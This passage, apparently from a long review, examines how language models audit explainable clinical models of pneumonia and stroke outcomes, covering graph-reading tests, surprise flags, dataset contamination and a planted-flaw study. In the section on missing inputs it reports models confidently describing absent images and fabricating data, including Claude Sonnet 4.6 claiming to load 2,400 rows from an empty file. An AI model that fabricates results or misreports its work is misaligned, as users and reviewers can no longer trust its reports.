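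GPT-4 correctly gave the difference in log-odds as 0.074. This means that the odds of dying are about 8% higher in the older group, other things being equal, whatever the intercept is. An auditor who has only the graphs can therefore ask for changes in the odds instead of probabilities. If users want probabilities, the prompt has to include the intercept and the other contributions, and it is safer to do the conversion in code. An automatic check can catch cases where the intercept or other contributions are left out. The check in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires the baseline, the cited contributions and any remainder to add up to the stated estimate.

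GPT-3.5's answer about the 82-year-old was much worse. It used the interval from 80.5 to 81.5 years, gave the risk as "around 0.264 (or -0.264 in log-odds)", and then attributed this number to a value of 0.238. A careful reader would probably notice the contradictions. GPT-4's error was harder to spot because its answer gave a clear method, the right interval and a sensible warning that other factors also matter. The researchers accepted that result.

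### Swapped and inverted graphs

When GPT-4 correctly describes a familiar relationship, it may have read the graph or remembered the answer. Bordt and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by altering graphs to contradict well-known facts. They first asked about the effect of sex on survival in the Titanic model. GPT-4 reported that being female greatly increased the chance of survival, with a value of 1.397, and connected this to the policy of evacuating women and children first. The researchers then swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 now reported that being male contributed 1.397 and being female had a negative effect. It called the finding counterintuitive and suggested that other variables might be responsible, but it did not explain why the result was surprising.

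Bordt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a model that uses the Iris dataset to predict whether a flower is *Iris setosa*. The dataset contains measurements of flowers from three species, and GPT-4 had seen it in training. GPT-4 correctly described *Iris setosa* as having short, narrow petals and wide sepals. The researchers then turned every graph upside down but still told GPT-4 that the model predicted *Iris setosa*. GPT-4 reversed its description to longer, wider petals and narrower sepals. The printed part of its answer recommended checking the result against expert biological knowledge but did not mention that the description was wrong for this species.

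In both cases GPT-4 followed the graph, although answering from memory would have produced the opposite answer. This is better evidence that it reads the graphs than any number of correct descriptions of unaltered ones. But with only two cases, the result could be due to chance. If GPT-4 followed altered graphs only half the time, it would still pass two independent tests one time in four. The researchers call their evidence "far from conclusive" and say only that GPT-4's answers are frequently based on the model it receives.

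The alterations were also easy to notice. The graph for sex has only two values, so swapping them reverses the whole relationship. In the Iris model, every graph showed an effect in the wrong direction. A more typical flaw affects only a small part of a long graph, such as a drop in risk above a certain creatinine level. A language model could describe the familiar overall trend and miss the exception. To measure how often that happens, researchers would have to alter single intervals in many graphs, by different amounts and in both expected and unexpected directions, and repeat each question several times.

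The Iris result also shows that reading a graph faithfully and recognizing that it is wrong are different tasks. Recognizing errors matters at least as much to an auditor. The language model is told to use both the graph and outside knowledge, which can conflict. It will correct the graph without saying so if it relies too much on outside knowledge, or report a serious error as an ordinary fact if it relies too little.

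### What a summary of the whole model leaves out

GPT-4 then combined its descriptions of the graphs into a summary of the whole pneumonia model, about 250 words long, which Lengerich and colleagues print. According to the summary, age is the most influential input, with risk rising particularly after 73. Fast breathing and high blood urea nitrogen (BUN, a marker of kidney function) also raise the risk, as do having more diseases, low systolic blood pressure, and very high or very low levels of oxygen, glucose, potassium and pH in the blood. The summary mentions uncertainty about age, heart rate and albumin, and ends with a general call for caution.

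Bordt and colleagues write that everything mentioned in this description is "entirely correct and grounded in the actual model". But it covers only 11 of the 46 inputs, and none of the 27 categorical ones. It therefore omits asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, the three inputs whose apparently protective effects made the pneumonia data famous. It also omits cancer, which clearly raised the risk in the 2015 model. If the importance scores that GPT-4 received were averages over all patients, effects on small groups would have ranked low, which may explain the omissions.

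The summary also leaves out the details of the graphs it does cover. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents an additive model of the same pneumonia data in which the contribution of age rises from −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties. Above 100, it drops sharply to the level of patients about 30 years younger. A reader who knows only that risk increases with age would expect the model to rate a 101-year-old as high-risk.

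The language model may not have caused such an omission. When Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 which patients were most at risk, it named those aged 88.5 to 106, describing them as the oldest group in the graph. If the text gave this range as a single interval, it could not have shown a drop after age 100. Either their model had no drop, or simplifying the graph had removed it before GPT-4 read the text. An auditor who finds a detail missing from a summary therefore has to compare the encoded text with both the summary and the original graph.

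The summary also warns of very low oxygen levels without mentioning that a zero in these records stands for a normal or missing reading. Someone who applied the summary to the records would wrongly infer a high risk from a zero for oxygen. The graph would not cause this mistake, because it gives zero its own value.

A prose summary is hard to score as a whole because it makes no exact predictions to compare with the model's. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the language model instead built a simple substitute for each audited model, using queries and a calculator. On average, the substitutes' predictions differed from the original models' by 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's substitutes. For a patient with a 14% risk, an error of 0.126 changes the probability by about 1.5 percentage points. GPT-4's summary of the pneumonia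 model can't be scored this way because the only number it contains is the age of 73.

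## Asking for surprising effects

A graph can be described accurately and still not make sense, so the auditor also asks the language model to compare the graph with its knowledge of the world and report any contradictions. A flagged effect is a mismatch between two curves, the contribution f(x) that the additive model has learned and the contribution e(x) that the language model expects. The statistical test for jumps also compares two curves, but the researchers define the second one themselves by straightening the step. A language model usually leaves e(x) unstated, so the auditor cannot check it.

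A flag depends on the expectation as much as on the graph, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | The graph agrees with the expectation | The graph contradicts the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| **The graph is sound** | No flag | A discovery, or a gap in the language model's knowledge |
| **The graph is wrong or unsafe to act on** | No flag, and the error stays hidden | The flag an auditor is looking for |

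A language model asked for surprising effects can miss errors that agree with common belief. For example, the flat stretch of the 2015 heart-rate graph looked reasonable although no data supported it. If a loan model overstates the risk of lending to people from poor districts, the error could go unnoticed for the same reason.

A flagged effect is a discovery if the additive model is right and the expectation is wrong, but such discoveries seem to be rare. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in eight stroke-outcome models without planted flaws. Only 11% of these relationships held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen ones.

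The language model's expectation may also be too simple. A model that favours straight lines, or lines that only rise or only fall, as some did in *Elicitation Matters*, might flag an ordinary bend as surprising. An auditor could ask the model to describe the expected curve in writing before showing it the graph, and have a doctor check the description, but the model might then judge the graph against a different expectation.

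### From notes on single graphs to a ranked list

Lengerich and colleagues used the system prompt, which gives instructions for the whole conversation, to tell GPT-4 to "pay special attention to values or patterns that appear abnormal". They added that it was very important to alert the user to them. After each graph, they asked for the most important surprising aspects of that graph in at most five sentences. GPT-4 then combined its notes into a ranked list for the whole additive model.

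This wording implies that every graph contains something surprising. It does not let GPT-4 report that a graph looks normal or define how large a mismatch has to be to count as surprising. The ranking is also based on GPT-4's own judgment of importance, so a high rank does not mean that an effect is large or concerns many patients.

The list omits some details from the notes. In its note on creatinine, GPT-4 wrote that risk fell above about 5.0 and again above about 10.4. It suggested that few patients might have levels this high or that they might receive more aggressive care, and it pointed out the wide confidence intervals. The list mentions only the fall above 5.0, without the uncertainty. One general sentence about possible causes covers all the flags, so a reader of the list cannot tell which ones GPT-4 had described as doubtful.

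### Six flags in the pneumonia model

The list for the pneumonia model contained six inputs. Lengerich and colleagues did not grade the flags, but a reader can judge most of them using clinical criteria.

| Input | What GPT-4 called surprising | Would it surprise a doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Risk falls at extremely high rates | Yes, but it may be noise |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk falls as pressure rises | No |
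| Albumin | Some levels are negative; risk rises up to about 2.1 g/dL | Negative levels are impossible; the rise is ambiguous |
| Percentage bands | Risk rises sharply between 42 and 62 | Mostly not |
| Creatinine | Risk falls above about 5.0 mg/dL | Yes |
| Sodium | Risk peaks at 156 to 159, falls sharply at very high levels, and is lower than expected at very low levels | In part |

The blood pressure flag looks like a false alarm. GPT-4's stated reason was that high blood pressure usually indicates severe health risks. That is true of heart disease and stroke over many years, but in a patient with pneumonia, low pressure is the more urgent danger sign because it can mean that the circulation is failing. *Expanded A-DROP Score* lists the criteria of two pneumonia severity scores. CURB-65 counts a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg as a sign of danger, and A-DROP counts one of 90 or below.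 Neither gives points for high pressure, so a flag on only the upper end of the graph might have been justified. But GPT-4 flagged the whole downward trend, which it had reported as an ordinary finding in its summary of the same model.

Bands are immature white blood cells that enter the blood during serious infections. *Bacterial etiology and mortality rate in community-acquired pneumonia*, a study of 250 patients at a Thai hospital, includes a share of bands above 10% among its criteria for a systemic inflammatory response. A patient with 42% to 62% bands should therefore be at high risk, as the additive model predicts. GPT-4 called the pattern "nonlinear", but a nonlinear effect is not necessarily an error. A drop in risk above 62% would be worth checking, but GPT-4 did not mention one.

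The same criteria include a pulse above 90, so a fall in risk at extremely high heart rates is surprising. The fall could still be an artifact of how the model was fitted. GPT-4's earlier summary of the model listed heart rate among the inputs with considerable uncertainty.

*Hyponatremia and hospital outcomes among patients with pneumonia* (Zilberberg, Exuzides and colleagues, 2008) compared 649 patients who had low sodium with about 7,300 who did not. Of those with low sodium, 10.0% needed intensive care and 3.9% a ventilator, compared with 6.3% and 2.3% of the others. A low predicted risk at very low sodium therefore seems odd. However, the patients with low sodium were also older and had more other diseases. An additive model has separate graphs for age and number of diseases, which can account for part of the extra danger, so its sodium graph should show a weaker effect than the raw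 comparison. GPT-4 did not state what risk it expected, so it is unclear whether it allowed for this. At high sodium, the sharp fall in risk beyond the peak at 156 to 159 is odd, but the peak itself is not, since levels above about 145 are abnormally high.

The creatinine flag is probably the most useful. Kidney trouble makes pneumonia more dangerous, so one would not expect the risk to fall as creatinine rises. The study of round numbers in clinical practice found a similar fall in intensive-care records, where it coincided with greater use of dialysis. Bordt and colleagues report that a clinician rated GPT-4's note on creatinine as "accurate and potentially useful". They do not describe the clinician's specialty, the rating procedure or any other answers the clinician saw. With one favourable rating out of one, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.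 The same clinician might well have rejected the flag on blood pressure.

GPT-4's list, like its summary of the model, omits the apparently protective effects of asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain. All six inputs on the list are measurements with many possible values, and most of the flags concern extreme values, where there are usually few patients and the curve is least certain. The stroke audits also produced a mixture of real oddities and false alarms, and 60% of the problem reports that could be checked against the model turned out to be wrong.

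### Three meanings of one albumin flag

Albumin, a blood protein, tends to be low in seriously ill people, but its level cannot be negative. Either the records contained a wrong value, or the software introduced the error when it fitted the model or converted the graph to text. GPT-4 was right to report the negative level, although a short program that checks each input for impossible values would have found it too.

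The rest of the flag, about an "initial increase" in risk up to about 2.1 g/dL, is harder to use because it gives neither a starting point nor a size. Lengerich and colleagues found three possible meanings:

- **From 0 to 2.1:** The difference is mostly due to missing measurements, which the records store as 0. The auditor would need to find out why some patients had no albumin test.
- **From 1.0 to 2.1:** The difference is mostly due to a single jump at 1.5. The auditor would need to check whether it appears in most refits of the model.
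- **From 1.5 to 2.1:** The risk rises gradually. The auditor would need to look for a reason why patients with slightly more albumin did worse.

GPT-4 had the exact values, so the vagueness came from its wording. An auditor can avoid this by requiring every flag to include both ends of the interval and the change in log-odds between them.

### Surprises without a model

Lengerich and colleagues also asked for surprises without supplying a model. They told GPT-3.5 that it would be interpreting an additive model of deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. For each surprise, they wanted the input, the values concerned and a score from 0 to 5. GPT-3.5 listed five:

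| Input | Supposed surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Mortality is "significantly higher or lower" at 18 to 30 and 70 to 85 | 5 |
| Blood pressure | Both extremely high and extremely low values raise the risk | 5 |
| Length of stay | Patients who stay one to three days die more often | 4 |
| Smoking | Current smokers die less often than others | 4 |
| Season | More patients die in winter | 3 |

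A careful reader would doubt some of these claims. Saying that a rate is "higher or lower" would be true of almost any graph. The researchers' pneumonia model used only information from the first 48 hours in hospital, so the total length of stay could not have been an input. The smoking claim is harder to dismiss because it resembles the real asthma effect.

GPT-3.5 also contrasted its blood pressure finding with a "common belief" that extremely high pressure is the main concern. Lengerich and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 invented this belief, since the danger of extremely low pressure is well known. They did not apply the same criticism to GPT-4's flag on blood pressure, which relies on much the same assumption.

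When GPT-4 received the request without a model, it replied that it could not view any graphs, gave examples of patterns that would be surprising, and asked for more information. This was the right response, but it was only one trial, and newer systems often fail to notice that something is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about images after removing the images. The models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result. A language model may find it easier to notice a missing list of intervals than a missing image, but a tendency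 to invent disease is worrying in a system that an auditor asks to find abnormalities.

Missing data can have a similar effect. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven language models research tasks that they could not complete honestly. In all three tasks with missing data, every model made up data, though some disclosed it. One data file contained nine column headings and no rows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, calculated statistics from them, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file. Removing the prompt's pressure to finish reduced undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data as often as before.

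An auditor should therefore tell the language model that "nothing surprising" and "no graph received" are acceptable answers. This may make it more likely to report a missing graph, but the software should also confirm that each graph has arrived. Asadi and colleagues propose comparing a system's answers with and without the images. If the answers hardly change, the system is not using the images. For an additive model, the auditor can send the surprise prompt once without graphs and look more closely at any flag that appears in both runs. Such a flag may still be correct, since some real effects are easy to guess, but it is not evidence that the language model read the graph.

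A language model can also call a graph surprising when it has no basis for expecting something else, as GPT-4 did with the home planets in the *TalkToEBM* example. The dataset is fictional, so general knowledge doesn't suggest what the graph should look like, and GPT-4 seems to have used "surprising" to mean "large". GPT-4 later suggested environmental, technological or cultural reasons for the difference, but the graph contains no evidence for them.

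### When the training text includes the data or the findings

A flag can match the graph and still come from the language model's training text. Researchers call it contamination when that text includes the material they test the model on. The pneumonia records have never been public, so they are unlikely to be in GPT-4's training text, but papers about them may be. Conference slides by Caruana (2017) also described the asthma effect, four years before GPT-4's training data ended.

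Contamination can distort an audit in two ways. The language model may repeat a published surprise without reading the graph, which makes its audits look better than they would be on new data. It may also fail to flag the published effect because it has learned to treat that effect as normal for these patients.

There is little sign that GPT-4 copied its six flags from its training data. It did not list asthma, the best-known surprise in these data, and the study that connected falling risk at high creatinine to dialysis first circulated in 2022, after GPT-4's training data ended. Newer language models may have been trained on both that study and the 2023 paper with GPT-4's list, so the pneumonia model is no longer a good test of whether a language model can find surprises by itself.

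It is easier to test whether a language model has memorized a dataset than whether it has read about one. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, use the fact that most public tables circulate as text files with their rows in a fixed order. They developed four tests:

- **Header test:** The language model sees the first rows of the file and has to continue with the next ones.
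- **Row completion:** It sees consecutive rows from a random place and has to produce the next row.
- **Feature completion:** It sees one row with a nearly unique value missing, such as a name or a long decimal, and has to supply it.
- **First token:** It has to produce only the beginning of the next row, and the researchers compare its accuracy with always guessing the most common beginning.

Nobody can work out a passenger's name from the passenger's age and fare, so a language model that repeatedly gets such values right must have seen them. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model has not seen the data, because it may have stored the data in a form that the prompt does not retrieve.

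GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the opening rows of all six popular datasets in the study. For four of them (Titanic, Iris, Wine and Diabetes), the other tests also gave evidence of memorization, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that both models had memorized essentially the whole file. The researchers found no memorization of five newer or less accessible datasets, including Spaceship Titanic. Four of the six datasets in the earlier graph-reading tests were therefore at least partly familiar to GPT-4. This should matter little when GPT-4 reads values from a graph, since the dataset file does not contain the contributions of a newly fitted EBM, but it matters more when GPT-4 judges whether a graph looks surprising.

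Memorization can greatly improve results. GPT-4 predicted survival on the Titanic with 96% accuracy from the original records, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Changing some irrelevant digits and disguising the names lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 82%. Across the memorized datasets, small changes like these and other reformatting lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points, but they made no difference on unfamiliar data. Replacing the input names with codes and rescaling the numbers lowered accuracy on every dataset except Spaceship Titanic, where knowledge of the real world is of little use.

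Later work suggests that the problem continues and that these tests miss part of it. In *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025), GPT-4o recovered the column names of a heart-disease dataset and produced realistic rows. This is weaker evidence than copying exact rows, since column names also appear in tutorials. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) ran the four tests on openly available language models and found almost nothing for Titanic or Adult, a popular income dataset. They then used multiple-choice questions that required the language model to fill in missing values or pick the real row out of five, and found signs of contamination in four of eight public datasets, including Titanic and Adult. But they count any result significantly better than random guessing as a sign of contamination, and a language model might achieve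 that without having seen the file, using only the general knowledge that first-class tickets were expensive. They also stress that a negative result does not prove that a dataset is new to the language model.

Researchers can get better evidence when the training data are public. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, searched the training tables of Tabula-8B, a language model for tabular data, and found test examples copied word for word. Removing duplicate rows does not reliably solve this, because copies of a table can use different column names. Gorla and Puduppully also found training data that revealed the relationship being tested. For example, a table that matches dates with weekdays can supply the answers to a test on weekdays without containing any of the test rows.

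Papers about a dataset can do the same. A language model that cannot reproduce a single pneumonia record may still have learned that patients with asthma did well, and none of the four memorization tests would reveal this. Withholding revealing names is one way to control for it. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to suggest readable features of DNA sequences. It found, as biologists already knew, that a high density of the letter pair CG marks the places where Polycomb proteins begin to silence genes. For a second run, the researchers withheld the name Polycomb and two related terms from the language model, and changed the prediction task slightly. Every type of model that could represent CG density selected it again.

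An auditor has to label the inputs, because a language model has no basis for flagging the effect of asthma as surprising if the input isn't labeled as asthma. But the auditor can leave out the dataset's name and other identifying details. It also helps to reverse a well-known effect, such as that of asthma, and check whether the answer changes with the graph, as in the earlier Titanic test.

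## Measuring the auditor with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many effects in the pneumonia model were errors, so nobody can say what share GPT-4 caught. Researchers can get around this by planting errors in a model without telling the auditor where they are. They also need models without planted errors to check for false alarms, because an auditor that flagged every effect would catch every error. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* describes a November 2026 test of this kind on 32 models, including EBMs.

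### Thirty-two models of stroke outcomes

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. The researchers trained their models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and kept the 7,686 who joined later for testing. The 25 inputs describe the patient at enrolment and include age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. The models predicted two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, the researchers trained a logistic regression with some curved terms, an EBM with up to ten pair terms, a set of gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. All eight models were about equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.789 to 0.794.

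The researchers then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a function δ to its log-odds:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

| Flaw | δ(x) | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup with too low a risk | −1.0 | Patients who met two or three conditions at once (6% to 13% of the training patients) |
| Reversed direction | −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)) | One established risk factor |
| Implausible step | +1.0 or −1.0 | Above a random cut point in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke |

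In the second row, x_ref is the same patient with the risk factor set to a reference value. The reference value is "absent" for a yes-or-no factor and the median for age. Substituting δ into the first formula gives f′(x) = f(x_ref) − (f(x) − f(x_ref)), so a factor that raised the log-odds by 0.77 now lowers them by 0.77. In an EBM without pair terms, this would flip one graph upside down around its reference value and leave the others unchanged.

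GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 8 clean and 24 flawed models in three independent runs. It saw only the log-odds that a calculator returned for inputs it chose, not the models' graphs or weights. Its task was to write a surrogate (a formula that reproduces the model's predictions), list any problems, and list any relationships that a doctor would not expect. The prompt defined the three kinds of problem and allowed the list of problems to be empty, but did not mention that any had been planted.

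The researchers set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them. A reported step counted as a match if it had the right input and sign and its cut point was within 10% of the input's range from the planted one. For a reversal, GPT-6 Astra had to name the factor. For a subgroup, at least half of the patients in either the reported or the planted group had to be in both, and the reported shift had to be −0.5 or lower. In a last review before the runs, the researchers found and fixed a problem that could have let the calculator's error messages reveal the code that added the flaw. The logs of the 1,219 calculator calls contained no attempt to look inside the tool.

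### A faithful surrogate with 128 terms

The surrogates followed the audited models closely. R², the share of the variation in a model's log-odds that its surrogate reproduces, averaged 0.976 on the later patients' inputs, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that an analyst would typically fit. For the EBMs, the figures were 0.990 and 0.973. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks hardly changed the result (0.951 with the weights, 0.947 through queries).

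This accuracy required long formulas. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, and the analyst's had a median of 42. The researchers accept that a clinician could not read such a surrogate at a glance. A surrogate is also unnecessary for an EBM with 25 inputs and ten pair terms, because at most 35 graphs contain its exact calculation.

A surrogate can also have a high R² despite a serious error. Suppose a surrogate is perfect except that it omits a shift of −1.0 for 6% of patients. If its constant absorbs the average of that shift, the mean squared error is 0.06 × 0.94 ≈ 0.056. If the model's log-odds have a variance of 1.5, R² is 1 − 0.056/1.5 ≈ 0.96. The analyst's surrogates had about the same R² on average, although they included only two products of inputs, and neither matched a planted subgroup. A faithful surrogate therefore doesn't prove that an auditor has noticed a flaw.

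### Sixty-nine detections in 72 runs

GPT-6 Astra reported the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models rather than 72 runs, and the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

All three failures involved one model, a logistic regression predicting death in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. This was the weakest of the eight reversed effects: it had raised the log-odds by 0.29 on average, while the others had raised them by 0.44 to 1.75.

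The six flaws in the EBMs are the most relevant to component graphs. GPT-6 Astra found each of them in all three runs.

| Outcome | Planted flaw | Patients affected | Where component graphs would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Effect of age reversed | 96% | Age graph, upside down |
| Death or dependency | Effect of a leg or foot deficit reversed | 75% | Graph with two values, swapped |
| Death | −1.0 above a systolic pressure of 179 | 28% | Step in the blood pressure graph |
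| Death or dependency | −1.0 above 29 hours since the stroke | 24% | Step in the graph for delay |
| Death | −1.0 for patients aged 80 or over with a partial anterior circulation syndrome (a type of stroke) | 12% | Pair term |
| Death or dependency | −1.0 for patients who had taken aspirin and had a visible infarct on a scan | 6% | Pair term |

The researchers also wrote an audit script that used no language model, and it found all 24 flaws. It searched for subgroup shifts of at least 0.5, steps of at least 0.5, and factors on a list of established risks that lowered the predicted risk. None of its 45 reports failed the researchers' check, but this was almost guaranteed because the script and the check used the same measures.

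### What a reviewer of a clean EBM would face

The audits produced 1,132 problem reports, of which 81% described steps. Runs on clean models listed more problems than runs on flawed ones, with means of 17.3 and 10.0. Perhaps small irregularities seemed less important next to a large error. The kind of model mattered even more:

| Audited model | Reports per run |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.5 |
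| Neural network | 4.1 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 19.0 |
| EBM | 22.5 |

EBMs and boosted trees predict in steps, so an auditor that looks for steps will always find some.

The researchers tested each report against the model. A reported step or subgroup passed if it changed the log-odds by at least 0.25 in the stated direction. A report of a wrong direction passed if the factor lowered the predicted risk on average. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed, although the researchers had expected at most 10% to fail.

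Most of the failed reports described something present in the model. In 412, the effect was present on average but smaller than 0.25, and nearly all of these effects were steps in the EBMs and boosted trees. Those steps had a median size of 0.15, enough to raise a 20% risk to about 22.5%, and one in eight was under 0.05. Another 79 reports were true for at least 5% of the training patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, described something the researchers could not find in the model. The researchers devised these three classes after seeing the results, so this breakdown is weaker evidence than the preset check.

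The study gives no separate figure for clean EBMs. As a rough estimate, a reviewer could apply the shares for all models to a list of 22.5 reports:

| Result of checking the report | Share of all reports | Number in a list of 22.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the preset check | 38% | 8.6 |
| Real on average but too small | 36% | 8.2 |
| True only for some patients | 7% | 1.6 |
| Not found in the model | 14% | 3.3 |
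| Not checkable | 4% | 0.9 |

The list for a clean EBM was probably longer, with about 33 entries if clean EBMs exceeded the EBM average by the same ratio as clean models exceeded the average for all models. The eight or nine reports that pass may describe real changes in risk, which can exceed 0.25. Some could also describe genuine faults that the model learned from the data, since "clean" only means that nobody planted a flaw.

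A busy reviewer might read only the first item, which worked very well for the flawed models. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in 6 of those runs, and in 11 the researchers could not find it in the model. If one model in ten had a flaw as large as the planted ones, the first item in 100 audits would be a serious flaw about 9 times and something else about 80 times. If a program first discarded every item that failed the check, about 9 of the 32 remaining first items would be serious flaws. GPT-6 Astra's high detection rate is therefore useful only with a second step that separates the serious flaws from the other items.

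Reports that an effect runs in the wrong direction deserve particular suspicion. They most resemble the asthma effect because they depend on what the language model expects from medical knowledge. Of the 113 checkable reports of this kind, 22 passed, and at least 21 of those must have been planted flaws, since 21 runs correctly named the planted reversal. Another 29 were true only for some patients, and the researchers could not find the remaining 62 in the model. GPT-6 Astra recognized an inverted risk factor almost every time there was one, but it also reported inversions in models where the factor worked normally.

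This happened even though the prompt, unlike GPT-4's prompt for the pneumonia model, allowed an empty list and restricted problems to those that "a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected". It might work better to tell the language model to ignore steps below 0.25, but the audit would then miss real treatment effects that small.

### Unexpected relationships in later patients

The researchers also asked whether the language model could use a prediction model to find something new about patients. They used only the clean models and merged the three runs on each, which gave 601 relationships that were not on their list of established risk factors. They tested every relationship in the patients who joined from April 1995 onwards, using a logistic regression that included all 25 inputs. A relationship held if its effect had the predicted sign and a 95% confidence interval that excluded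 zero.

For comparison, they ran the same test on random pairs of inputs and on candidates from a regression scan, which searches the training data for the strongest effects without using a language model.

| Source | Held, as proposed | Held, after a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
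| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The first comparison with the scan is uneven because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its best candidates. In the second, fairer comparison, the researchers kept only the relationships that also had the right sign and a clear effect in the training data, and the two methods did about equally well. Many of GPT-6 Astra's successes were repeats, since it found the same relationship in several models. When each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of the 66 checked for GPT-6 Astra held, and the scan had already found 16 of those 19.

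The low success rate is compatible with the high R² because a flexible model learns some of the noise in its training data, and an accurate description of the model includes that noise. Readers can rely on a faithful description to learn how an EBM calculates risk, but they need new data to learn what is true of patients.

GPT-6 Astra estimated the probability that each relationship would hold in later patients, but its estimates were poor. Their mean squared error, known as the Brier score, was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

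Refitting the model does not expose every artefact. In their earlier study of simulated patients, Liu and Yang trained three networks on resamples of the same data. All three contained an interaction between two laboratory values, estimated at −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85, that was not in the formula used to generate the data. An auditor who measures a jump in every refitted curve can discard unstable effects, but would miss an artefact that the training procedure produces each time.

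New data cannot expose every dangerous effect either. The asthma effect, for example, would have held in later pneumonia patients too.

### From queries to component graphs

The planted flaws were large. Most shifted the log-odds by a full point, and the researchers reversed only effects of at least 0.25. The asthma effect, at about −0.22, would have been too weak to qualify. The one flaw that GPT-6 Astra missed was also the weakest reversal, so its detection rate for effects like asthma could be much lower than 96%. Component graphs may help the language model find small effects on yes-or-no inputs, because the text includes the exact contribution next to the input's name. They may make small effects harder to find for continuous inputs, where the text also includes every small step.

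GPT-6 Astra also knew which three kinds of problem to look for. The usual request for "surprising" effects in component graphs is vaguer, and some known faults, such as the code of 0 for a normal heart rate, belong to none of the three kinds. Nusrat and Nusrat gave their auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, no hint of what might be wrong. It received four written rules for deciding whether a radiotherapy request needed a physicist's attention, along with the weights of a small neural network, and had to say whether the network followed the rules. It named the broken rule in all 15 networks that ignored a rule or used a shifted threshold, but found only one of three hidden triggers, which changed the decision for a narrow range of tumour volumes.

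Healthy networks were harder to judge. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared two of the five without being pressed for an answer and a third only tentatively, raised a false alarm on the fourth, and never reached a verdict on the fifth. The researchers consider these results more important than the detection rate, because an auditor must be able to say that nothing is wrong. Claude had an exact written standard to compare the networks with. An auditor of component graphs has to rely on general knowledge instead, so clearing a sound model is likely to be at least as difficult.

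The script's perfect score in the stroke study counts for less because its designers knew the kinds of flaw and gave it the list of risk factors. With component graphs, however, most of that advantage is easy to obtain. A short program can read an EBM's tables and list every step above a chosen size. It could also check the direction of each input's effect against a list of expected directions, which a language model could write once and a doctor could correct. A language model would then be most useful for finding oddities that nobody thought to specify.

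The stroke study covered one dataset and one language model. The trial is public, and the prompt describes it closely enough that GPT-6 Astra could have recognized it. Prior knowledge of the trial could have helped the model find the unexpected relationships, but is unlikely to have helped it find flaws that a program had drawn at random. The choice of language model probably matters more. In their simulated study, Liu and Yang also gave three other GPT-6 models, once each, a network with a planted bias against women farmers over 65. Two found the group but put the age limit at 70, and the third missed it. Two of the three also raised a false alarm on an unbiased network, as GPT-6 Astra did in one of six runs.

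The largest gap is that GPT-6 Astra queried the EBMs instead of reading their graphs. Its queries covered the combined effect of all terms, so it could find the two planted subgroup flaws. TalkToEBM's text omits pair terms, so an auditor relying on it could see at most a weak trace of those two flaws in the single-feature graphs. But the text includes confidence intervals, which the calculator did not provide and which could help a language model dismiss small steps as noise. If an EBM has no pair terms, each graph also shows the same effect for every patient, so no claim could hold for some patients but not on average. That would remove one source of failed reports.

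### Tests that plant effects in the data

The closest test with component graphs is *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026), from a group that includes Caruana and Lengerich. The group altered public tables of 1,000 rows on subjects such as house prices and bicycle rentals. They planted either a fault in the data, such as a disguised code for missing values, or an effect of one or two inputs on the outcome. A program confirmed that each effect was detectable in the altered table. Six language models then answered 140 questions each, first with Python alone and then with additional statistics, including the graphs and pair terms of a fitted EBM.

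| Language model | Effects found with Python | Effects found with EBM graphs and statistics added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.8% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.6% | 82.8% |
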